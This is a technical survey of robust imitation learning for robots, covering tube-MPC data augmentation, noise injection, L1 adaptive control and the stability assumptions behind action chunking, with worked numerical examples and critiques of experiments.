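After one demonstration, tube sampling kept the drone within its limits, but the network did not copy the expert closely. Without wind, its cost was nearly seven times the expert's. Sampling near the path gave a much closer copy, but one that failed more often in wind. Tube sampling probably gave a worse copy because the same small network had to fit a much wider region, with labels that became less accurate towards the region's edges. More demonstrations with exact labels narrowed the gap.

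On the real drone, the network trained on two demonstrations completed five flips in a row, each with a rotation lasting about half a second. It also completed all three flips attempted with a hanging load and all three with a drag surface attached. For the flips with attachments, Tagliabue and How increased the gains of a separate controller that holds the drone's attitude, so the robustness did not come from the network alone.

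### Learning from camera images

These networks receive the drone's position directly. *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning* (Tagliabue and How, 2022) trains a network that must infer position from a downward-facing camera. The network also receives noisy measurements of velocity and tilt.

The expert in this version works from noisy measurements too, a setup called output feedback. It uses an estimator, which predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction with each measurement. The tube now has to cover both the distance between the true and estimated states and the distance between the estimated state and the plan.

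Suppose the controller in the one-number example measures the state to within 0.05, and its estimator corrects each prediction by 0.7 times the difference between the measured and estimated states. The estimation error also halves at every step, but each step can add up to 0.1 from the disturbance and 0.7 × 0.05 from the sensor. It can therefore reach 0.135/0.5 = 0.27. The distance between the true state and the plan then follows

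(next distance) = 0.5 × (distance) + 0.7 × (estimation error) + w,

so it can reach (0.7 × 0.27 + 0.1)/0.5 ≈ 0.58. This is nearly three times the half-width with exact measurements. Most of the increase comes from the estimator's delay, since the half-width would be 0.48 even with a perfect sensor.

Each extra state also needs a camera image. Tagliabue and How built a three-dimensional model of a room from 145 photographs taken during one real flight. For every state they sampled from the tube, they rendered the view from that position and labelled it with the correcting controller's action. With 200 samples per step, a 30-second flight at ten steps per second gives 60,000 labelled images.

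In simulation with sensor noise and wind forces of 15% to 20% of the drone's weight, the tube-sampling variants all reached at least 90% success after a single demonstration. After two demonstrations, they succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of runs. DAgger with random wind needed 120 demonstrations to reach 90%, and training it to comparable reliability took more than twice as long. After 150 demonstrations, plain DAgger succeeded in 17% of runs and plain cloning in 0.8%.

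The camera results are weaker evidence for real flight than the earlier results. Only the photographs came from a real drone, and the test images came from the same room model as the training images. The tests therefore do not show how the network would handle changes in lighting, moved furniture or errors in the reconstruction.

### The guarantee does not carry over to the network

Training passes on several parts of the controller's design. The recorded paths already keep a distance from the limits, and the labels show how to correct deviations throughout the tube. However, the proof that the state stays in the tube applies to the controller's exact formula. As in the earlier stability analysis, the network's copying error ε acts as another disturbance:

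e(t+1) = (A + BK)e(t) + w(t) + Bε(t).

If the network's error in the one-number example can be as large as 0.02, the tube's half-width grows from 0.2 to (0.1 + 0.02)/0.5 = 0.24. A plan that leaves room for only 0.2 could then break a limit. The engineer can design the tube for a total disturbance of 0.12, but has to show that the network's error is at most 0.02 everywhere in the wider tube.

With one state variable, a few samples are enough to bound the network's error. If the network matches the labels at −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and its error changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, the error is at most 0.02 throughout the tube. With eight variables and sparse sampling, the labelled states are much farther apart. In a box that extends 1 unit from its centre along each axis, each corner is about 2.6 units from the nearest face centre. The network is probably still accurate at the corners because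 the labels change linearly with the state at each step, but the samples alone don't guarantee this.

Tagliabue and How include the network's errors in the disturbance w when they state the problem, and testing with less force than the controller was designed for leaves some margin for those errors. But they do not prove that the errors stay within that margin, and they leave robustness certificates for the network to future work.

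The tubes' sizes are also estimated from simulations with random disturbances, which can miss the worst case. In the one-number example, the error comes close to 0.2 only if the disturbance pushes the same way at almost full strength for several steps, which independent random draws rarely produce. The linear controller also omits a condition on the end of each plan that proofs use to guarantee that the next planning problem has a solution, and relies on a long planning horizon instead.

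### Adding noise to the expert's actions

When a person demonstrates a task by steering a robot arm, there is no feedback matrix or disturbance bound to use for generating extra training data. DART instead adds noise to the person's actions and records how the person recovers. It alternates between collecting demonstrations and updating the noise so that the noise resembles the learned policy's errors. Unlike in DAgger, the expert controls the robot throughout.

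*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that simpler noise is enough. Zhang and colleagues collect all the data in one round:

1. Record half of the demonstrations without noise.
2. In the other half, execute π*(x) + σz at each step, where z is a random vector of length at most 1 and σ is a fixed noise scale. Record only the expert's intended action π*(x) as the label.
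3. Fit a policy to both halves by ordinary behavior cloning.

In the one-number example, noise makes a wrong slope easier to detect. Noise with σ = 0.1 keeps the state moving around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.067. The wrong-slope policy then has a typical action error of 0.04, compared with at most 0.006 on the clean demonstration.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The expert's closed loop is exponentially δISS. The dynamics may be unstable without the expert.
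- The dynamics and the expert policy are smooth, so their slopes change at a limited rate.
- The learned policy is also smooth, and its slope is limited.
- The noise scale σ is below a constant that depends on these smoothness and stability limits.

The result is then

(expected squared imitation gap, summed over T steps) ≤ constant · (T/σ²) · (expected squared action error on the mixed data, summed over T steps),

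where each step contributes at most 1 to the left-hand side. The absence of exponential growth does not contradict the lower bound for unstable dynamics, which applies to learners that see only undisturbed expert runs.

The noise does not have to move the state in every direction, although Simchowitz and colleagues' result for varied demonstrations required this. Copying errors and noise both enter through the actions. If no action can move a state variable, a small action error can't either, so a wrong slope in the policy along that variable has little effect. The noise spreads the state most in the directions where action errors grow most, so the data contain the most information where the policy needs it. Nonlinear dynamics can carry deviations into other directions, but the resulting movement is proportional only to the square of the original deviation.

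### How much noise to add

The clean half of the data removes a trade-off in choosing the noise scale σ. With noisy runs alone, Zhang and colleagues obtain a bound of order e/σ² + σ², where e is the squared action error on the noisy data. If e = 0.0001, the bound is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it is 0.02, ignoring constants and the horizon. With the mixed data, the σ² term disappears, so raising σ to 0.5 reduces the bound to 0.0004 if the system is smooth enough to allow that much noise.

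Some error of this kind is unavoidable without clean runs. Zhang and colleagues show this with the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the expert u = −x, which reaches zero in one step and stays there. With many state variables, noise of scale σ almost always leaves the state at a distance of about σ from zero, so the data contain almost no states much closer to zero. A smooth policy can therefore fit all the noisy data and still take an action of order σ² at zero, a mistake that a single clean run would reveal.

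The theorem gives the upper limit on σ only up to unknown constants, so an engineer has to find it by experiment. For the simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set the maximum noise level based on how often the noise made the expert fall. At the highest level, the expert's runs still contained about 80% of the time steps they would have had without falls.

### Tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid

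The experts in both tasks were networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each demonstration lasted up to 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues trained five policies for each setting and tested each policy on 100 runs. They compared fixed noise with DAgger and DART, which received the same total number of demonstrations in five rounds.

The HalfCheetah experiments used noise scales from 0.01 to 1. A scale of 1 is large for this robot because it changes each of the six motor commands, which range from −1 to 1, by about 0.4. With enough noise, the learned policy performed much better than plain cloning and matched the two iterative methods. Recording the noisy action instead of the expert's intended one made performance collapse, because the policy then had to fit the noise as well.

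They also varied the share of clean runs while keeping σ at 0.5. Once the data contained enough noisy runs, the exact share made little difference. A more detailed version of the theorem predicts this, because its factor of T applies only to the probability of large action errors. Once such errors are rare, extra noisy runs add little.

On the humanoid, fixed noise reliably improved on cloning, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by DAgger's early policies and overly aggressive noise shaping in DART. Their plot omits error bars, so the ranking is less certain than the HalfCheetah result, but it suggests that adapting the noise to the learned policy is not always worth the extra rounds.

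The smoothness condition excludes many MPC experts, whose actions change slope abruptly when a limit becomes active. Noise can also make long action chunks harder to learn. The policy predicts each chunk from one observed state, but the later labels in the chunk also reflect noise that arrived after that observation, so the policy has to fit targets it cannot predict. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

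## Can a second controller correct the learned policy while it runs?

Training on noisy or augmented data prepares a policy for the disturbances its designer expected. An engineer can also leave the learned policy unchanged and add a second controller that estimates disturbances as they happen and adjusts the policy's commands.

How much a second controller helps depends on what causes the drift. In the continuous-time version of the one-number system, dx/dt = 0.2x + u, the expert uses u = −0.7x. If the learned policy copies the expert exactly but a steady wind adds 0.1 to dx/dt, the state settles at 0.2 instead of zero. A second controller can detect the wind by comparing the measured motion with the motion the model predicts.

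Now suppose there is no wind, but the learned policy is the wrong-slope rule u = −0.1x. The state grows exponentially, as the model predicts for those commands, so there is no difference between the two for the controller to correct. A controller of this kind makes the real system behave like the model, but the learned policy still has to behave well on the model.

### How L1 adaptive control works

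Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao set out the theory of L1 adaptive control in a 2010 book. Pathak and colleagues summarise it for a system of the form

dx/dt = q(x) + h(x)u + δ,

where the engineer knows q and h but not δ, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The controller has three parts:

1. A state predictor runs the model alongside the real system: dx̂/dt = q(x) + h(x)u + δ̂ + A(x̂ − x). Here x̂ is the predicted state, δ̂ is the current estimate of δ, and A is a stable matrix chosen by the engineer.
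2. At fixed intervals of length T, the controller updates δ̂ from the prediction error x̂ − x. It chooses the constant value that would cancel the existing error by the next update.
3. A low-pass filter smooths the estimate, and the controller subtracts the result from the policy's command. The correction v follows dv/dt = −ω(v + δ̂), where ω is the filter's bandwidth. A larger ω lets faster changes through.

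In the wind example, with A = −5 and an update every 10 milliseconds, the estimate reaches 95% of the wind's true strength after one interval and stays there. Updating every millisecond raises this to 99.5%.

The filter slows the controller's response to an estimate that is available almost at once, but it is needed because real commands take time to act. The predictor models them as immediate, so an unmodelled delay produces a prediction error that looks like a disturbance. Without the filter, the controller would react to this false disturbance before its previous correction had taken effect. The table shows the trade-off for the wind example, with time in seconds and assuming near-continuous updates.

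| Correction | Largest deviation caused by the wind | Longest delay before the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
| ω = 5 | 0.015 | 0.26 s |
| ω = 50 | 0.002 | 0.03 s |

Making the filter ten times faster reduces the deviation about eightfold, but the system tolerates about an eighth as much delay. The filter also keeps measurement noise from reaching the motors and lets the engineer update the estimate quickly without making the commands change equally fast.

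*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) lists earlier uses of L1 adaptive control on a 5.5%-scale NASA transport aircraft, a Learjet and drones. The basic technique has therefore been used in real flight, but the combinations with imitation learning described below have only been tested in simulation.

### What the input can and cannot cancel

Matched uncertainty enters the system through the same channels as the control input. Consider a motorised cart on a conveyor belt, with position p and velocity v relative to the belt:

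dp/dt = v + b,  dv/dt = u + w.

The wind w is matched, because the motor can cancel it by applying u = −w. The belt's speed b is unmatched, because it changes the position directly, while the motor can directly change only the velocity.

Suppose the policy is u = −p − 2v and the belt moves at 0.05 metres per second. The cart settles 0.1 metres from its target, driving against the belt at the belt's speed. An L1 controller's predictor also detects the belt, but the controller uses only the matched part of the estimate, so the 0.1-metre error remains however large ω is. The original policy's feedback has to limit the effect of unmatched uncertainty. A different feedback law could return the cart to its target, but the cart would still have to drive against the belt to stay there.

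### Splitting the imitation gap in two

Gahlawat and colleagues use an L1 controller in their Distributionally Robust Imitation Policy, or DRIP. They train the policy with TaSIL and add L1-DRAC, a version of L1 adaptive control for systems with random disturbances. They describe the real system as

dX = [f(t, X) + g(t)u + Λ₁(t, X)]dt + Λ₂(t, X)dW.

The functions f and g form the known model, Λ₁ is the model error, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous form of random noise. The unknown function Λ₂ sets how strongly the noise acts in each state.

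The analysis compares three trajectories. Let x* be the expert's trajectory on the model, x′ the learned policy's trajectory on the model, and X the trajectory of the real system under the learned policy and the L1 controller together. By the triangle inequality, going from X to x* directly is never longer than going through x′:

E|X − x*| ≤ E|x′ − x*| + E|X − x′|,

where E denotes the average over starting states and noise. The first term on the right contains only copying errors, and the second contains model errors, noise and differences in the starting state. Taking the maximum over time gives a bound on the total gap of ρ(policy) + ρ(L1).

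For the policy term, Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the expert's loop contracts at rate λ on the model. If the size of g is at most G, choosing the free constant in their proof optimally gives a gain of G/λ from action errors to the state. For the scalar expert, this gain is 1/0.5 = 2, as before. TaSIL's theorem then gives a bound of order log(n)/n for n demonstrations.

L1-DRAC supplies the second term. It guarantees a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the real system's distribution of states and the model's. This is the smallest typical distance that states must move to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee covers distributions rather than individual states because Brownian noise has no maximum size, so no tube of finite width is certain to contain the state. All distributions within that limit of the model's form an ambiguity set, and following this set over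 time gives a tube of distributions.

More demonstrations do not reduce ρ(L1), because the L1 controller is not trained. With enough data, model error and noise therefore dominate the bound. Reducing the allowed failure probability from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the leading term of the policy bound by 100, but the leading term of the L1 bound by only 4.

Gahlawat and colleagues simulated a system with four state variables and a known neural network in its dynamics. The expert cancelled the network's effect and added stabilising linear feedback. The researchers trained the policy on 20 trajectories from the model and tested it on an ensemble of 100. The TaSIL policy behaved as predicted on the model itself, but became unstable when they added model error and noise that both grew with the size of the state. Adding L1-DRAC stabilised the system and kept the imitation gap bounded.

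This supports dividing the work between the two parts, but the test was favourable because the system had as many inputs as state variables, so all the uncertainty was matched. Gahlawat and colleagues also do not compare their corrective controller with a simpler one or report the value of the guaranteed bound for this system.

### What the combined bound assumes

The engineer has to know a contraction rate that holds in every state when the expert controls the model. A designed expert may come with such a rate, but a human demonstrator does not. The engineer also has to know constants that limit the uncertainty in every state. Model error may grow at most linearly with the distance from the origin, and noise at most with the square root of that distance. Experiments can show that a proposed constant is too small but cannot prove that it is large enough everywhere.

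The model may come from the demonstrations. Gahlawat and colleagues assume only that it is accurate on the recorded trajectories, so Λ₁ has to cover its errors elsewhere. This is more realistic than assuming that a learned model generalises, but it still requires a noise-free model to reproduce trajectories recorded on a noisy system. Two demonstrations from the same starting state would generally differ, whereas the model predicts only one trajectory for a given policy. Gahlawat and colleagues say that any remaining error on the data can be added to the bound.

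A harder problem is that L1-DRAC requires contraction under the learned policy, but the assumption is about the expert policy. Gahlawat and colleagues propose treating the difference between the two policies as another perturbation that grows at most linearly with the state, and designing the L1 controller to withstand it. In the scalar example, the learned loop again contracts only if the slope error is below 0.5. TaSIL reduces this error on the demonstrated states, but L1-DRAC also requires contraction away from them.

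The last condition affects what the bound compares. L1-DRAC needs a limit on how far the learned policy's states typically lie from the origin, which TaSIL's loss does not provide. Gahlawat and colleagues meet this requirement by measuring the gap from the training sample instead of the full distribution of the expert's starting states. The bound therefore limits the real system's average distance from the recorded demonstrations, but does not directly limit its distance from the expert if both began in a new state.

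### Training for the disturbances that remain

The L1 controller never removes every disturbance, so the policy will still meet states away from the demonstrations. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Ahmed Aboudonia and Naira Hovakimyan, July 2026) bases its worst-case training loss on the form of the L1 guarantee. The loss covers every distribution of states within Wasserstein distance r of a demonstrated state, and gradient ascent can search for the worst one. When r is zero, the loss is the same as in ordinary TaSIL.

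A safety term in the loss covers limits the expert did not allow for. For each demonstrated state, the model predicts the next state z under the learned policy. If the safe region consists of m linear limits cᵀz ≤ d, with each c of length 1, and the acceptable risk is α, the loss adds a penalty whenever

cᵀz + r√(m/α) > d.

The square root appears because a small Wasserstein distance still allows a few runs to deviate a lot. If 5% of runs move by a distance s and the rest don't move, the distributions are only √0.05 · s ≈ 0.22s apart. With two limits, a risk of 5% and r = 0.02, the policy's plan has to stay about 0.13 inside each limit.

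Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested this on a simulated drone with 12 state variables. The expert planner flew the drone in a horizontal circle of radius 0.8, and the safe region limited both horizontal coordinates to at most 0.8. The circle touches both limits, so even a perfect copy has no safety margin. The learned policy updated the drone's target position and heading ten times a second, while a fixed linear controller stabilised it. Training used 10 trajectories of 150 points each.

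They compared four cases:

- Without uncertainty, the standard TaSIL policy followed the circle but did not avoid the unsafe region.
- With uncertainty, the same policy drifted away from the circle.
- Adding L1-DRAC brought the drone closer to the circle, but it still entered the unsafe region.
- With the new training loss and L1-DRAC, the drone followed the expert along most of the circle and turned inwards near the limits.

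The model error was again matched and consisted of waves at 3 to 4 radians per second, while the L1 filter had a bandwidth of 5. Even with a perfect estimate, such a filter leaves 51% to 62% of each wave uncancelled. This may explain part of the remaining drift, and it leaves error for the training loss to handle.

The simulations show the intended behavior, but they don't certify safety. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose r by experiment because calculating it requires the learned policy, and training that policy requires r. They also say that the need for a contracting learned loop deserves more thorough analysis. The safety term is only a penalty, and it applies only one step ahead from the demonstrated states.

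A planner can instead use the same L1 guarantee as a constraint. In *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026) combine the guarantee with model predictive control, which must keep the probability of failure within limits each time it plans. They use the L1 bound to account for uncertainty about the system and sampled data to account for uncertainty about its environment.

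### Correcting a learned velocity field

For policies that learn a velocity field, Pathak and colleagues put the adaptive controller between the field and the robot's own tracking controller. The executed velocity is then

dz/dt = f(z) + u₁ + u₂ + σ,

where z is the robot's position, f the learned field, u₁ a correction towards the planned path, u₂ the L1 correction, and σ the velocity error, as before. Because the input here is a velocity command for every coordinate, σ is matched by construction. The engineer doesn't need access to the motor controller, which many commercial robots keep closed.

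The first correction, u₁, uses a Lyapunov function V of the distance between the robot and a target point z* on the planned path. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest u₁ that makes V fall at a chosen rate in the model.

Pathak and colleagues choose the target z* by finding the part of the next stretch of the planned path that best matches the robot's recent movements. They use dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that run at different speeds, and the search never goes backwards. If z* were chosen by the clock and somebody held the robot still for a second, the target would move on without it, and the correction would then pull the robot across a corner to catch up.

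The simulations covered ten LASA pen strokes and four periodic letter shapes. The table gives the distance from the planned path as a share of the distance with the learned field alone. In the first row, the robot executes commands perfectly and the disturbance acts directly on its velocity. In the other rows, a simulated tracking controller follows the commands, and "matched" and "unmatched" describe how the disturbance enters that lower-level system.

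| Disturbance | Strokes, path correction only | Strokes, with L1 | Letters, path correction only | Letters, with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, perfect execution | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Matched waves | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Unmatched constant | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Unmatched waves | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Matched waves and unmatched pulses | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

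The L1 correction improved every result, including those with unmatched disturbances, which the motors cannot cancel directly. It can reduce the effect of these disturbances because Pathak and colleagues apply it at the velocity level, where they still appear as errors. The improvement was smallest for matched wave disturbances on the letter shapes.

These distances are all relative to the learned field's planned path, so they do not measure how well the field reproduces the demonstrations, and a badly learned stroke would score well if it were followed accurately.

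Pathak and colleagues also prove that the robot stays in a tube around the planned path. If V is the squared distance, the tube's radius is the robot's initial distance from the path plus any margin ε the engineer chooses. A smaller ε requires a faster filter and more frequent updates. But the theorem leaves out delays, because it treats σ as a smooth function of the robot's current position. It therefore does not show how fast the filter can be before delay destabilises a real robot.

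### Turning demonstrations into local controllers

*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, a 2023 paper by Adam Block and others, makes corrective feedback part of what the policy learns to produce. It replaces each demonstrated action ū, taken in state x̄, with a small controller of the kind that tube MPC uses:

u = ū + K(x − x̄).

The learned policy directly outputs x̄, ū and K, which define a feedback controller. It predicts a chunk of these controllers at once, and each one reacts to the current state when it runs.

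In the discrete one-number example, an ordinary chunk of eight actions lets a deviation grow by a factor of 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 before the policy observes the state again. With feedback gain K = −0.7, the deviation shrinks by a factor of 256 over the same eight steps. Unlike an L1 controller, this feedback reacts to any deviation from the chosen path, whether a gust or an earlier copying error caused it. But it does not estimate model errors, so a steady wind would still leave an offset.

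The paper calls the procedure that finds K a synthesis oracle. For every demonstration, the oracle must return controllers that reproduce the demonstrated path and make nearby trajectories converge to it. If the dynamics are known and smooth, an engineer can build the oracle by linearizing them around the demonstration and solving a standard recursion for the feedback gains. The oracle solves only local control problems and doesn't require information about how the expert planned the task.

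A synthesis oracle replaces DRIP's assumption of a contracting expert, which poorly describes people who pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The oracle gives each path its own stabilising controllers, and a generative model such as a diffusion policy learns how often to choose each path.

### Why the policy needs added noise

The generative model can still fail if a tiny change in the state completely changes which controllers it chooses. The theory therefore requires that nearby observations give nearly the same probabilities of choosing each controller. Adding Gaussian noise to the observation ensures this. If the policy observes a single state and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the probability of any choice differs by at most 5 percentage points between two states that are 0.01 apart.

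Many engineers already add noise to observations during training. The paper's method, HINT, adds the same noise when the policy runs. Suppose that 90% of the demonstrations are in state A at some moment and 10% are in state B, and that the states are one standard deviation of the noise apart. A policy trained on noisy observations treats each observation as uncertain. If it then receives exact observations, it picks B's controllers in only about 7% of runs, because it picks A's controllers for many observations of B, A being more common. Adding noise at run time brings the share back to 10%. Individual runs may follow a different demonstration from the one they started near, but the overall proportions match the demonstrations, and the local controllers correct for the small jump.

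With a suitable noise level, the guarantee bounds the probability that the learned and expert trajectories differ by more than ε at any given time, under the best pairing of their random choices. The bound is a sum over chunks, so it grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of chunks. The policy must observe the full state and may use a different rule for each chunk.

The first test used a simulated two-dimensional drone with an MPC expert. Policies that generated feedback gains did much better than those that generated only actions, for every number of demonstrations from one to ten. With gains and a lot of noise, a policy trained on one demonstration outperformed a policy trained on ten with neither gains nor noise, although its results varied widely between training runs. Noise without gains quickly worsened performance. The gains contain information about the dynamics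 that the action-only policies lacked, so this comparison reflects the value of having a model as well as the value of the method.

Experiments on three simulated manipulation tasks tested the noise separately. The robot used a position controller with fixed gains, so the policy only had to generate target positions. When the noise was substantial, adding it both in training and at run time worked much better than adding it in training alone. Small amounts of noise made little difference compared with none, apart from a slight improvement in a block-pushing task and in a pick-and-place task with few demonstrations. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that noise added in training should also be added at run time than that noise is needed at all.

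Generating gains also makes the learning problem larger. For a system with HalfCheetah's 17 state variables and six actions, the policy would have to output 125 numbers per step instead of six. Fixed position controllers avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues' 2025 theorem on action chunking later showed that ordinary actions can be enough when such a controller already makes the system stable. Neither approach solves contact. When a gripper touches an object, the forces change abruptly, and a linear approximation made just before the touch can give the wrong gains just after it. The paper leaves stabilising such systems as an open problem.

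## Do the assumptions hold in the tasks robots are trained on?

Most of the guarantees assume that some part of the system is stable, that it changes smoothly from state to state, and that the policy has access to the state. Researchers often tested these guarantees on systems they had built to meet those conditions. Manipulation tasks, such as picking up objects or opening drawers, may not meet them.

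### Measuring what happens to one wrong action

Aryan Goyal, an independent researcher, tested the stability assumption directly in an October 2026 preprint, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. For each state, the test works like this:

1. Start the simulator in that state and replay the recorded actions.
2. Start again from the same state, but add random noise to the part of the first action that moves the gripper. The noise is about as large as the policy's typical action error on held-out demonstrations. Replay the remaining actions unchanged.
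3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the two runs over the next K steps. Its slope is the growth rate λ.
4. Average the rates from eight perturbed runs.

A negative λ means the deviation shrinks. The scalar expert, which halves deviations at every step, has a λ of −0.69. In a second version of the test, the policy replans at every step in both runs, and both runs use the same random numbers, so any difference between them comes from the perturbation.

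Goyal labels a state stable or unstable only if λ is at least ln(2)/K in magnitude, so that the fitted deviation halves or doubles within the window, and at least 2.365 standard errors from zero. All other states are unresolved.

The twelve tasks come from three simulated collections, robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa. Single-task diffusion policies performed the robomimic tasks and two of the MimicGen tasks, and NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model GR00T N1.5 performed the RoboCasa kitchen tasks. The other two MimicGen tasks had no trained policy, so the replanning test covers ten tasks.

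The table shows results without replanning, starting from demonstrated states. All columns use a window of 24 steps except the last, which uses 8.

| Task | Median λ | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 0.015 | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Move a can | 0.009 | 2.9% | 82.0% | 15.1% | 60.6% |
| Square nut | 0.017 | 1.5% | 70.6% | 27.9% | 62.4% |
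| Hang a tool | 0.026 | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 0.007 | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| Nut assembly | 0.009 | 4.7% | 75.2% | 20.2% | 40.1% |
| Square nut, MimicGen | 0.020 | 1.6% | 68.6% | 29.8% | 63.7% |
| Stack blocks | 0.019 | 0.3% | 81.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% |
| Open a cabinet | 0.016 | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 74.4% |
| Open a drawer | 0.018 | 2.5% | 93.2% | 4.3% | 77.3% |
| Counter to cabinet | 0.020 | 0.1% | 94.0% | 5.9% | 84.7% |
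| Turn on a tap | 0.023 | 1.0% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 84.5% |

Clearly stable states are rare in every task. At the median rates, a deviation grows by 18% to 87% over 24 steps. Most unresolved states failed the check on size, not the check on noise, so the deviation stayed roughly the same in those states. That is better than exponential growth, but repeated errors in the same direction would still add up.

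Even with replanning, only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable at the twofold threshold, while hundreds were unstable or unresolved. Replanning often stopped a deviation from growing but rarely made it shrink. The diffusion policies had learned from demonstrations without added noise or recoveries, so these results do not measure how well the noise-injection methods would do.

### How far to trust the measurements

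This is a preprint by one author, and all the tasks are simulated. Each test adds a single error, so the results cannot show whether errors from successive chunks accumulate.

The results also depend heavily on the window's length. For lifting a block, shortening the window from 24 steps to 8 raises the unstable share from 21% to 70% but barely changes the stable share. Deviations grow quickly during the first few steps and then level off, so a short window mostly covers the period of growth.

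The reported counts do not match the stated threshold, either. With a 24-step window, the threshold should be 0.0289. For opening a cabinet, 5% of the growth rates are above 0.038, so at least 5% of the states should have passed the check on size, but only 4.7% did. The counts fit a threshold of 0.0433, which corresponds to doubling in 16 steps, and the 8-step labels appear to use the same value. If so, "unstable" means 2.8-fold growth in the 24-step results but only 1.4-fold growth in the 8-step results. Under the stated rule, the 24-step unstable share for the cabinet task could be from 3% to 21%.

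This problem doesn't change the finding that stable states are rare. Without replanning, they made up at most 12.5% of the states in any task, even with the most lenient threshold Goyal tried. The exact share of unstable states is much less certain.

### Does position control make these tasks stable?

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a fast low-level position controller makes such tasks stable in open loop. Part of the disagreement may come from the type of command. Suppose the controller closes half the distance to a target position u at each step:

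x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(u(t) − x(t)).

One wrong target moves the arm off its path, but the deviation then halves at every step. If u is instead a displacement from the current position, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), one wrong command shifts the arm permanently. With some delay in the motors, the deviation would rise for a few steps and then level off, much as it did in Goyal's tests. Goyal attributes the levelling off to the geometry of the task.

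Incremental stability allows a deviation to grow before it shrinks, so early growth does not rule it out. Slow convergence is also hard to detect. With ρ = 0.99, a deviation shrinks by only 21% in 24 steps, so the state would count as unresolved. Objects complicate this further, because a controller that returns the arm to its path does not put back a block that the arm has knocked aside.

Answering this question would require repeating the test at the same states with both types of command, recording the arm and the objects separately, and following each run well past the low-level controller's settling time. If deviations in both the arm and the objects die out under position targets, Zhang and colleagues' assumption holds for those tasks. If they persist or grow, open-loop stability cannot explain why chunks help there. A version that adds an error at every chunk boundary would also show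 whether errors accumulate.

Success rates suggest that stability is only part of the explanation. Tool hanging has the highest median growth rate in the table, yet *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues) reports that chunks raised its success rate from 28% to 75%. Moving a can has a much lower growth rate, and its success rate rose from 84% to 97%, though it had less room for improvement.

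Lazzati and colleagues also point out that under ideal position control, where the arm goes almost exactly to its target, the error does not grow exponentially even without chunks. It is of order T²ε for a policy that chooses one action at a time and T²ε/k for one that chooses chunks of k actions. For 64 steps and chunks of 8, these are 4,096ε and 512ε, while their bound for smooth dynamics in general is about 43 million ε.

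### One stability constant or many

The exponential form of incremental stability uses a single rate ρ for every state, but Goyal's rates vary widely within each task. For tool hanging, the middle 90% of rates range from −0.025 to 0.114, so over 24 steps a deviation could shrink by 45% or grow 15-fold. A single ρ has to hold even in the worst state, so if deviations keep growing anywhere, no ρ below 1 satisfies the condition.

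Local growth can still be harmless. If a deviation shrinks by 20% per step for 20 steps in free space and then grows by 10% per step for 5 steps near an object, it ends at about 2% of its original size. An analysis with state-dependent rates could prove this, as long as it measures every deviation on the same scale.

A robot might also be able to recognise risky states. Goyal trained a network to predict the open-loop labels from camera images and the robot's joint readings. Where there were enough stable examples to test it, the network ranked a random unstable state above a random stable one 63% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting the rate, and predictions with replanning were less reliable. Using such a network to choose when to replan would help only if replanning corrected the error, which it rarely did in these tests.

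### Contact

Many of the theorems assume a limit on how steeply the dynamics or the policy can change, and contact can break that limit. For example, a peg that arrives 1 millimetre to the left of a hole's edge might drop in, while one that arrives 1 millimetre to the right lands on the rim. If the hole is 30 millimetres deep, the 2-millimetre difference between them grows to about 30 millimetres. The ratio grows without bound as both starting positions get closer to the edge.

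Soft materials can make the transition smooth, but the constants may still be too large to be useful. For an expert with gain 2, TaSIL's theorem allowed a demonstration error of about 0.031 when the policies' slopes changed by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. If an expert switches from a gentle approach to a firm push within a short distance, that limit might have to rise to 500, which would reduce the allowed error to about 0.00003.

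Contact can also remove errors. Two grippers that descend towards a table from slightly different heights end up at the same height once they touch it. A single stability constant does not capture both effects.

The available evidence on contact is indirect. Among the robomimic tasks, tool hanging requires the most precise insertion and has the highest median rate, but Goyal warns that this does not show that difficulty caused the growth. The results also don't separate states with contact from states without it. Lazzati and colleagues say dynamics are smooth in many robotic settings, and Zhang and colleagues believe their noise-injection results should extend to piecewise-smooth systems, but neither claim provides a constant that an engineer could use for a peg at the edge of a hole.

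### Cameras and missing information

Most of the theorems also assume that the policy observes the full state. Tagliabue and How relaxed this assumption for their camera-guided drone, but they assumed that sensor errors stay within a known bound and that one noisy measurement is enough to recover the whole state. This may be reasonable for a drone flying over a room it has already photographed, but it is less so when a gripper hides the object it is holding, because a single image may then fit many object positions.

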